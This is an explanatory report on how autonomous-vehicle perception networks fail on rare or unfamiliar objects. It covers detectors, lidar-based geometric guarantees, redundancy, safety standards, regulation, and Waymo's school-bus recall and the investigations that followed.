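Yan and Elger's method needs no extra training. It takes the region that a network has labelled "road", fills in the outline, and treats any holes as possible objects. It then uses CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions, to compare each hole with text descriptions of the 19 known classes. If one description matches with more than 80% confidence, the method discards the hole. This removes many false alarms, but it also makes the method depend on a classifier that can be confidently wrong.

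### From error rates to alarms per hour

A per-pixel rate of 0.07% doesn't directly give the number of alarms. In a 1920 by 1080 image, it amounts to about 1,450 pixels. If they are scattered, a simple filter can remove them, but if they form one clump, they would look like an object about 38 pixels across.

Detectors that judge the whole image are easier to convert. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network on clear-weather street scenes and tested whether it could recognise images from ACDC, a collection recorded in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Their best-documented score compares the network's internal response to an image with its responses to the training images. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the ACDC images, it also flagged 0.33% of the ordinary ones. At 30 images a second, that gives

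108,000 × 0.0033 ≈ 356 false alarms an hour

or one every ten seconds. If the car encounters a new kind of object every 50 hours, as in the earlier example, nearly 18,000 false alarms come between one such object and the next. Consecutive images resemble each other, so the false alarms would probably arrive in bursts, and the driver would notice fewer separate events.

The detector's performance depends heavily on the choice of score. When Schmidt and colleagues averaged the uncertainty of all the pixels instead, the detector had to flag at least 97.9% of ordinary images to catch 95% of those from ACDC. Even with the better score, it flagged 64% of ordinary images when the task was to recognise artificial fog. Most of that failure came from thin fog, which hardly affected the network's accuracy. For the thickest fog, the detector flagged 7% of ordinary images.

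Developers can cut false alarms by requiring evidence from several images. *LSRE* (2025) tested a monitor for risky situations on 30 minutes of uneventful simulated driving, and filtering over time reduced the share of images with a false alarm from 8.29% to 0.98%. That still amounts to 35 seconds of false alarm per hour, and the filter uses up some of the 22 images in which the car has to react. Tracking changes over time can also help catch missed objects, because a detector often loses an object gradually as something blocks the view. *TRIM* (2026) follows the internal activity of a lidar detector over successive scans, and recognised its misses better than a matching monitor that used one scan at a time.

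Frequent false alarms can make a monitor useless. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), several monitors raised so many false alarms that the driving functions could hardly use the classifier's output, and the driver would often have had to take over. A monitor built from readable rules avoided this problem while reducing the hazard by a similar amount.

Adding lidar still leaves a trade-off between catching unexpected objects and raising false alarms. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) scores each lidar point and lets camera images adjust the result, but caps the adjustment so that a bad image can't overwhelm the lidar data. On 1,960 scans of roads with unexpected objects, this cut FPR95, the share of normal points wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of anomalous ones, from 34.85% to 10.61%. At that setting, the detector still flags 20.55 million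 normal points, about 10,500 per scan, or nearly 250 for every anomalous point it finds.

### Evidence about the detector

A detector that catches 95% of unfamiliar objects on its benchmark makes the classifier twenty times safer only if it also catches 95% of the objects the classifier misreads. A classifier that misses one stopped car in 100,000 would then miss one in 2 million. A detector that uses the simple score S will catch a smaller share of the missed cars, because S is low whenever the classifier is confident, even when it is wrong.

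A separately trained detector would avoid that problem but would have distribution gaps of its own. It therefore needs the same kinds of evidence as the classifier, and the evidence is harder to collect because the test objects have to be unfamiliar. Even if a detector found the object in each of RoadAnomaly's 60 images, the rule of three would only show that it misses fewer than 5% of such objects. The objects also aren't a random sample of what lies on roads, because someone chose them.

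False alarms are easier to measure, but public recordings are often too short even for that. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) compares monitors at 30 to 120 false alarms an hour. According to the paper, the 50 minutes of driving in its test set are too short to measure a practical rate, such as one an hour.

### Something solid ahead

To avoid a collision, a car doesn't need to know what an obstacle is. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, put this mathematically. If O₁ to O_M are the areas that the obstacles occupy, the car must reach its destination while staying out of

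O₁ ∪ O₂ ∪ … ∪ O_M

and this combined area is the same whatever class each obstacle belongs to. A program that measures the area has no fixed list of classes, so an overturned bus is no harder for it than an upright one.

Bansal and his co-authors used an existing lidar program that relies on geometry and contains no neural network. The lidar sends out laser beams at fixed angles. From a height H, a beam pointing down at an angle ξ has a height of

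H − D·tan ξ

when it has travelled a horizontal distance D. The program works upwards through the beams in each direction and calculates the slope between neighbouring points. Where the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, it reports an obstacle.

For example, suppose a lidar is 2.184 m above the road and a stopped car is 40 m ahead. A beam pointing 3.2 degrees down reaches the road at 39.1 m, just before the car. A beam pointing 2.8 degrees down hits the car 23 cm above the ground. The line between the two points rises at almost 14 degrees, so the program reports an obstacle. Because every step is simple geometry, the team could prove how tall an object must be for the program to detect it at a given distance. For the lidar on Waymo's research recordings, that minimum height stayed below half a metre at distances up to 75 m.

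Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, turn this into a rule for the whole car. The usual networks keep driving, while the lidar program runs alongside them. If it finds an obstacle that the networks have not reported and that the car might hit, the car brakes. The proof covers stationary obstacles above the minimum height, as long as the car stays below the speed

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

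where a is the braking deceleration, L the computing delay and D the distance at which detection is certain, less any safety margin. With a = 7.5 m/s², L = 0.01 s and D = 75 m, the limit is about 120 km/h. With the coarser lidar in their simulator, detection of a car's rear end was certain only from about 21 m, so the limit fell to 64 km/h. Below that speed, a car whose networks had failed to report the obstacle did as well as one that braked from the start.

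The team also tested the program on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's recordings. Of 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision, an automatic check counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and ten to a single vehicle that the program had split in two, which left no real misses. The same vehicles appear in many successive scans, so the result is weaker evidence than it would be with 7,565 separate obstacles.

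Unlike a robustness proof around one photograph, this guarantee covers objects that nobody has recorded, and a reader can check its assumptions against the road:

- The laser must return from the first solid thing it meets. Glass, very dark surfaces, rain and smoke can prevent this. By the team's rule of thumb, haze cuts the range tenfold, which would lower the 120 km/h limit to 38 km/h. In dense fog the range drops below a metre.
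- The object must be wide enough for a beam to hit it, about 17 cm at 75 m.
- At least one beam must reach the road in front of the object, so very close obstacles need extra sensors.
- An authority must decide how tall an obstacle has to be before the car must stop for it.

The proof also doesn't limit false alarms, so the trade-off between false alarms and misses remains. Radar can provide a similar check and works better in fog, but has much lower resolution.

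### A certificate for a clear path

In *Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues propose a design in which the driving software must supply evidence that its path is clear, and a small separate program, the monitor, checks it. Checking this evidence is much simpler than interpreting a scene, so engineers might be able to verify the monitor even though they can't verify the networks.

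The evidence consists of lidar points, digitally signed so that the driving software can't invent them. The software sorts the points into objects and road surface, and the monitor applies five tests:

1. Neighbouring points of one object lie close together.
2. They move at compatible speeds.
3. Every cell of a grid in front of the car contains at least one point.
4. Points labelled as road are at road height.
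5. No object is within the car's stopping distance, given both speeds.

The third test matters most for missed objects. If the software leaves out the points that hit a pedestrian, the grid has a hole and the certificate fails. The software can't fill the hole by labeling those points as road, because they are too high. Assigning the pedestrian the wrong class doesn't affect the result.

Guajardo and colleagues tried the idea in a simulator on four kinds of scene. In one, modelled on the Tempe crash, the monitor called for emergency braking. They report no failure rates. Their tests don't detect when the software splits one object into several, and can fail when nothing is wrong if a surface lies at a steep angle to the laser. The tests also don't yet allow for sensor noise or missing points, which a real car would produce all the time.

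### Controllers that tolerate errors

A further approach accepts that perception will be slightly wrong and proves that the car stays safe anyway. Suppose a car is x metres from the centre of its lane. Once a second it estimates x with an error e, steers back by a fifth of the estimate, and drifts by w because of wind:

x′ = x − 0.2(x + e) + w = 0.8x − 0.2e + w

If e never exceeds 0.3 m and w never exceeds 0.02 m in either direction, a car that starts within 0.4 m of the centre stays there, because

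0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.02 = 0.4

The same calculation applies at every later step, so the proof covers the whole drive, whatever the images show, as long as each error stays within the bound. A single error of 3 m could put the car 0.94 m from the centre, which might be outside the lane.

Somebody therefore has to guarantee that e stays below 0.3 m. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, calculate such a bound from the network and use it in a proof about the controller. They demonstrated the bound calculation and the controller proof separately. The network in their example only decides whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, and their method assumes that its answer for the undisturbed image is exactly right. They describe bounds over all inputs as much harder to compute than bounds around one image,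 and say existing methods are limited to small, simple networks.

In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues start from the controller and calculate, for each position of the car, the largest set of estimates, centred on the network's typical output, that keeps the car in its lane. In a simulator, a real lane-detection network's estimates fell within the set more than 90% of the time for some positions. At 30 estimates a second, almost three a second could still fall outside the set, where the proof doesn't apply, although one such estimate rarely makes a car leave its lane. The rate was sometimes low when the car was in the middle of the lane and perfectly aligned, where it was safest.

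The safety proof is mathematical, but its link to the actual network rests on measurements in a simulator. Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge this and consider a formal link well beyond current techniques. A bound on the error in a car's distance also doesn't help if the system hasn't reported the car. The lidar program of Bansal and colleagues is more useful for missed objects, because its geometric proof supplies the missing guarantee within its stated conditions.

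### The arithmetic of redundancy

If two channels each miss 1 obstacle in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in a million. Now suppose that 5% of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both, such as fog or a dark object on a dark road. With p for the miss rate and β for the shared fraction, the probability that both miss is

βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.00005 + 0.0000009

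or about 1 in 20,000. The small shared fraction makes the pair fifty times worse than the independent calculation suggests. A third channel hardly helps if the same causes affect it too, since the first term stays as it is. Engineers call this common-cause failure.

The Bremen design for freight trains, which has three modules of two channels each, is meant to keep β close to zero. Gleirscher and colleagues pair each neural network with conventional image processing and give the channels separate cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring. A voter in each module compares the two channels and always takes the safer answer, so if they disagree about the distance to an obstacle, it uses the shorter distance. If the disagreement lasts, the voter signals a fault.

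The design relies on the channels to detect when weather obscures their view. Consecutive images without any shapes suggest fog, and white noise suggests snow or a sandstorm. Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one channel to detect these signs and trigger an emergency stop. They also assume that the software contains no programming errors, because its developers would follow the strictest railway rules.

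With these assumptions, the channels themselves hardly need to work. If each missed one obstacle in ten, a module would miss 1 in 100, and the hourly rate of missed obstacles would be

(2/24) × 0.01³ ≈ 8.3 × 10⁻⁸

which is still within the limit of 10⁻⁷. The safety of the design therefore comes almost entirely from independence, which is why even rare shared misses are enough to break the limit.

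The calculation also leaves out false alarms. Any one of the six channels can stop the train, so false alarms are up to six times as frequent as with a single channel. That may be acceptable for a freight train on its own track, but a car that stops without reason could be hit from behind.

### Correcting the classifier with rules

The behaviour of other drivers is evidence that doesn't come from the classifier. If several cars are driving across a junction from the side, the light ahead is probably red, whatever colour the network reports. Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, wrote such rules as a logic program. The program groups nearby vehicles that do the same thing within 20 seconds, and overrules the network when the group's behaviour contradicts it. If several cars change lane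 in the same place with no junction to explain it, the program infers an obstacle.

The team tested this in the CARLA driving simulator, in four towns with 100 or 200 other vehicles and some bad weather. In the third town with 200 vehicles, the network alone recognised 10% of red lights, and the rules raised this to 84%. In the fourth town with 100 vehicles, they raised it only from 8% to 21%. The network alone performed very poorly, so these gains don't show how much the rules would help a good one.

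The combined system scored 100% in all four recordings of stopped vehicles blocking the road, but every image contained an obstruction, so a program that always reported one would have scored the same. In a more informative test, the network found none of the animals that it had never seen before. When the team applied the rules only to images where the network was unusually uncertain, the system found 29% of the animals in one town and 33% in another, without false alarms.

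Rules of this kind need other traffic, so they can't help a car that is alone at a junction at night or is the first to reach an obstacle. They also depend on other drivers being right. If the cars ahead all run the same software, they may all enter a closed lane, and a car that followed them would repeat the mistake.

### Signs, signals and intentions

Most of these measures protect against driving into something, but they do much less when the danger comes from what an object means. Lidar detects the same flat disc for a 30 km/h sign and an 80 km/h sign, and the same shape for a red traffic light and a green one. Bansal and colleagues leave road-sign information out of their minimum requirements because a car doesn't need it to avoid an obstacle in its path. But a car that misreads a red light may have a clear path until another car arrives from the side, and their theorem covers only stationary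 obstacles.

Several of the recorded cases were of this type. Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs and between cones, where the way ahead was physically open. Lidar can detect an officer at a junction, but it doesn't show what the officer's hand signal means.

A map of permanent signs and signals can help catch errors such as mistaking the moon for a traffic light or a billboard for a stop sign. It doesn't show the current colour of a light or a sign that a road crew put up that morning. Engineers can also program the car to treat an unclear signal as red, but this works only if the classifier is uncertain, and it can be confident when it makes a rare error. A second camera network would catch some of the remaining errors, but both networks could misread a sign half covered by snow because they would receive images of the same visible half.

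Even a solid object's movement is hard to predict without knowing what the object is. A post and a child at the kerb are both outside the car's path, but only the child may step into it. If the car can't classify them, it has to assume either that neither will move, as Uber's software did with unknown objects, or that both might, and slow down for every post.

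## What safety standards and regulators approve

A manufacturer with test results, proofs and backup sensors still has to convince someone that the car is safe enough to sell. Industry standards describe what evidence to collect, and the law determines who judges it and whether that happens before or after the car reaches the road.

### ISO 26262 and malfunctions

ISO 26262, the car industry's main safety standard since 2011, deals with malfunctions in electronics and software, such as a short circuit or a programming error. Engineers list the hazards a malfunction could cause and rate each one for severity (up to 3), exposure to the situation (up to 4) and how hard the hazard would be for the driver to control (up to 3). They then, in effect, add the ratings. A total of 10 gives integrity level D (the strictest), 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality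 management.

A driverless car's failure to react to a stopped vehicle scores 10 (severity 3, exposure 4, controllability 3). If the analyst describes the situation as "overturned bus across the lane", exposure drops to 1 and the level to A, although the crash would be just as bad. The standard warns against splitting situations so finely that the level falls, but the example shows that the scheme is poorly suited to rare triggers.

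The level determines how strictly developers must work. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) describes two of the practices for software, which are inspecting the code and running tests that exercise its structure. A reviewer can check the line "brake if the distance is below 25 m" against a written requirement, but nobody can do that for one of AlexNet's 60 million weights. Test coverage is just as uninformative, since a handful of random images runs all of a network's code. Borg and his colleagues concluded, after a series of workshops with Swedish car engineers, that the standard "largely contravenes the nature" of deep networks.

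ISO 26262 sets a numerical target for level D of fewer than one dangerous failure per 100 million hours, but the target applies only to random hardware failures. If a classifier misses an overturned bus because no training photograph showed one, the standard doesn't count that as a malfunction, since the chip and the program both worked as designed.

### ISO 21448 and hazards without a fault

ISO 21448, usually called SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), was published as a full standard in 2022. It covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough. Uber's software in Tempe, for example, followed its rules correctly but had no rule for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

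The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers start from the requirements, identify risks and look for the conditions that could trigger each one. If a risk is unacceptable, they change the design, for instance by adding a sensor or excluding night driving, and start again. They test the system in the known hazardous scenarios, then look for unknown ones by driving on roads or running varied simulations, and add any they find to the known list. Finally, they estimate how likely the car is to meet a hazardous scenario they haven't found, and accept the design if this remaining risk is small enough.

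The standard addresses rare confusions and allows for some to remain, but it gives no method for estimating those that do. The manufacturer must choose a limit and defend it, and a statistical defence needs the enormous mileages already described. The standard covers foreseeable misuse by the driver but not deliberate attacks.

### Standards written with neural networks in mind

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) points out that neither standard explicitly mentions deep networks. It finds the fullest guidance in ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024 for AI in road vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800 directly addresses poor generalisation and lack of robustness, and recommends remedies such as redundancy, robustness tests and more varied training data. A PAS is a publicly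 available specification, which needs less agreement among countries than a full standard.

UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, covers the whole autonomous vehicle and requires a safety case. The manufacturer states a claim, such as "the car detects pedestrians well enough in its operational design domain", breaks it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. UL 4600 does not prescribe a particular test or pass mark. An assessor checks whether the argument is coherent and addresses a long list of known pitfalls, including inputs crafted to fool a network.

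Pavlitska and her colleagues also analyzed the hazards of a camera-based perception network. One hazard is a collision after the network fails to detect objects in new conditions. Their safety goal is to "ensure reliable detection and classification of objects in diverse and previously unseen driving scenarios", and the remedies they list include more varied training data and detectors for unfamiliar inputs. This is the right goal, but developers can't list all the unseen scenarios they would need to test.

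### A published safety case: SMIRK

Car makers keep most of their safety cases private. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, built an emergency-braking system for pedestrians largely to publish a complete safety case. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers insist that nobody should ever put it in a real vehicle. Its detector, YOLOv5, is newer than AlexNet-era classifiers but is still a convolutional network trained on labelled images.

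When SMIRK's radar finds an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, which means within 78 m at its top speed of 70 km/h, the detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few rules check whether the result makes sense, for example that the pedestrian isn't in mid-air. The car brakes only if the detection passes every check.

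The team identified two hazards. The car might miss a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, but the driver can still brake. Or it might brake hard for something that isn't a pedestrian, which can also kill, and which the driver can do nothing about. From these hazards they derived numerical requirements for the detector, which processes ten images a second:

- It must identify pedestrians within 80 m with 93% accuracy.
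- It may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 m.
- It may produce false detections at a rate of at most 0.1% per image.
- In 99% of sequences of five images, it may miss a pedestrian in at most one image.

The last requirement improves on a per-image error rate because it limits persistent misses. If misses were random, the detector could miss pedestrians in at most about 3% of images and still satisfy it. But a detector that failed to detect one pedestrian in a hundred in every image of that person would also satisfy all four requirements. Its miss rate would be a thousand times that of the imaginary classifier that misses one stopped car in 100,000.

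For evidence, the team followed AMLAS, a University of York method for building safety cases for learned components. AMLAS calls for 34 documents and other items covering requirements, data, training, testing and installation in the car. The team generated 4,928 simulated scenes from eight human figures, each in 616 combinations of speed, direction and starting position. It used three figures for development, two for internal tests and three for final verification. The verification figures were a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker. Keeping the figures separate prevents the detector from passing by memorizing them, but it limits the 1,848 verification scenes to three people.

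Reviewers from the participating companies also inspected the requirements separately and compared their findings, which let them estimate how many problems they had all missed. If one reviewer finds 20 problems, another finds 15, and 10 are the same, the document probably contains about 20 × 15 / 10 = 30 problems. The reviewers have found 25 of these between them, so about five remain undiscovered. The estimate is too low if the reviewers share blind spots, a problem that also arises with two similar classifiers.

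The largest remaining doubt is whether the data are complete. One requirement is that they include every type of pedestrian found in the operational design domain. The team took those types from the simulator's catalogue of figures, so the data were complete almost by definition. All the children in that catalogue are boys. The objects that SMIRK must not mistake for people are spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, and the developers list the weakness of such negative examples among their main lessons.

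The domain is also narrow, covering only rural roads in clear daylight with no other traffic and at most one upright pedestrian moving in a straight line. Herzberg's crossing in Tempe would fall outside it because of the darkness, the bicycle and the car's speed.

Unusually, SMIRK doesn't brake when its check flags an image as unfamiliar. This reduces needless braking, but it could overrule a correct detection of someone in a dinosaur costume. That may be a sensible choice when an attentive driver is the main protection. It would be dangerous in a driverless car, so reusing the safety case there would require redoing the hazard analysis. Within SMIRK's own limits, the safety case is unusually open to inspection, though it fills most of a long paper even for this toy domain.

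### Approval before sale or recall afterwards

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA doesn't approve the vehicles before sale. The current standards include no test of whether a learned classifier recognises unusual objects. If a defect poses an unreasonable risk, the manufacturer must recall the vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate and order a recall. States can add conditions, as California does with its permits for driverless cars.

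Europe, Japan and many other countries use type approval. An authority examines a sample vehicle and the manufacturer's documents, and only then may the manufacturer sell that type. The rules differ in how much they demand:

| Rule | What it covers | Main evidence before approval |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 152 | Emergency braking in cars and vans | Track tests with vehicle and pedestrian targets |
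| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping on motorways | Audit of the safety process, track and road tests |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles | Safety assessment, audit, tests, plan for reporting incidents |
| Draft UN regulation on automated driving | Automated driving systems generally | Safety case, audit, tests, plan for monitoring in use |

Regulation 152 lets a car fail up to a tenth of the test runs in a category, so passing it provides almost no evidence about rare confusions. The EU regulation suggests a much stricter indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing this by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, nearly three times Waymo's total by mid-2026, so in practice the authority has to rely on the manufacturer's argument. The EU originally capped such approvals at 1,500 vehicles of each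 type a year, which limited the harm if the argument was wrong.

The UN's working party on automated vehicles agreed on its draft regulation in January 2026 and sent it to its parent body, WP.29, for a vote in June. Countries have six months to object to a new UN regulation of this kind, so it could not take effect before late December even if WP.29 approved it in June. No car can therefore hold an approval under it in early December 2026. A parallel text is meant for countries such as the United States that don't use UN type approval.

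The EU's AI Act requires robustness and human oversight for high-risk AI, but for cars it mostly leaves those requirements to future vehicle rules.

None of these standards or laws certifies a classifier on its own as safe from rare confusions. Authorities approve vehicles or driving systems, and a safety case supports a claim about a stated use. Private assessors issue ISO 26262 certificates for components, including chips and software, that a supplier has developed against assumed requirements. Such a certificate shows that the supplier followed the standard's process, but it provides no evidence that a network will recognise an overturned bus. The car maker must still check that the assumptions hold in its vehicle.

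### How aviation treats learned components

Aviation regulators approve aircraft before they fly, and they expect engineers to trace every piece of code in the most critical software to a requirement. Their rules for ordinary software already allow mathematical proofs to replace some tests. Borg and Englund's team recommended that the car industry borrow from aerospace. *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (2023), a joint study by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, describes methods that carmakers could borrow.

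The network in the study estimates a mechanical bearing's remaining life from sensor measurements. The partners examined properties that an engineer can write down. For example, small measurement errors must not change the estimate much, and the estimate must not rise as the signs of wear get worse. A verification program can then try to prove each property over whole ranges of sensor readings.

As with the aircraft collision networks, these proofs are possible because every input has a physical meaning. EASA still treats a proof as one piece of evidence in a longer process it calls learning assurance, which also covers the choice of data, the training and the tests on the final hardware. The study did not certify the bearing network. EASA's early guidance concentrated on systems that assist or work with people and left more autonomous ones for later.

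A car company could follow the same order of work, fixing the domain and data requirements before training and having an outsider check them before release. The proofs would be much harder to copy, because a camera classifier has no equivalent of the wear property.

### The school-bus recall

The American approach relies on finding and correcting defects after release. Waymo's school-bus recall shows how well this can work when a hazard is easy to describe. Drivers must stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December, Waymo wrote that its cars had stopped or begun to stop for such buses and then driven on too early.

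It explained that the cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way and needing to move. By this account, the software detected the bus but wrongly prioritized moving out of its way over waiting for it, so the error was not a misclassification.

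| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | New software is on most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First known incident, which Waymo's own monitoring finds |
| October | Engineers identify the cause while studying a rise in such incidents |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates all 3,067 affected vehicles |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix worked |

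Waymo counted 12 citations related to the defect and no collisions. Correction after deployment looks quick so far. The last update came eight weeks after the first known incident, and no owner had to visit a garage.

But the incidents continued. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the new query covers 2,895 vehicles and will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported the fix complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had "received no citations since March".

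Both statements are compatible with several explanations. The fix came only eight weeks after the first known incident, so the period after it is probably much longer, and most incidents could have happened then even if the rate per encounter had dropped sharply. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, and nobody has published how many school buses the cars met. Waymo's reply is about citations, which depend on someone recording the event and issuing a ticket, and schools closed for the summer during those months. A query is not a finding that the remedy failed. Still, it seems clear that the November update didn't end the behaviour.

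In a later incident, on 12 January 2026 in Austin, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up pupils in clear daylight. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report that doesn't yet give a probable cause. Because a person gave the wrong answer about the signals, the case is poor evidence of a visual confusion by the software. It also shows that referring a doubtful scene to a human, a standard proposal for unfamiliar inputs, adds another possible source of error. The NTSB is also investigating a passing on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a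 Waymo vehicle*.

### Accepting unknown risk and watching for it

Every standard and legal route here lets some cars onto the road with unknown hazards. Supporters can point out that the alternative is human drivers, and that five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin that morning. When it announced the recall, Waymo claimed twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). If the overall record is that good, keeping the cars off the road until someone has found every rare error would mean more injuries. A company can also correct a whole fleet in a way that no one can correct human drivers, with one repair reaching thousands of cars in twelve days.

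Critics reply that the same update system spreads mistakes. Waymo said the August release had triggered the school-bus behaviour across the fleet. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher who led the drafting of UL 4600, wrote early in 2026 that the recall had "failed to fully address the issue" (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*). People outside the car, including children at the bus stop, also bear much of the risk without being asked whether they accept it.

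Monitoring only works for failures that somebody notices. Passing a school bus is unusually easy to notice, since the bus in Austin had cameras to record offenders and the school district kept a count. Most confusions that hurt nobody leave no such record.

How well later correction can limit the total harm depends on how the unknown risk is spread across confusions. Suppose a fleet drives 23,000 hours a day, roughly what Waymo's recent mileage implies at 25 mph, and its confusions cause one crash every 50,000 hours. If a single confusion causes all the crashes, and the company finds and repairs it in eight weeks, there will be about 26 crashes before the repair and none after. If a thousand confusions are equally likely to cause a crash, the first eight weeks will also bring about 26 crashes, but nearly every one will have a different cause. Repairing all those causes would remove less than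 3% of the risk, even if no update introduced a new error.

The school-bus defect was of the first kind, at least as Waymo described it in 2025, and rare confusions seem closer to the second. The main justification for releasing a car with unknown confusions therefore has to be that its measured harm is already low, while the fleet is still small enough to limit the damage if that measurement is wrong. Regulators could check this better if companies had to report how often their cars meet a hazard, such as a stopped school bus, and how often they respond to it wrongly.
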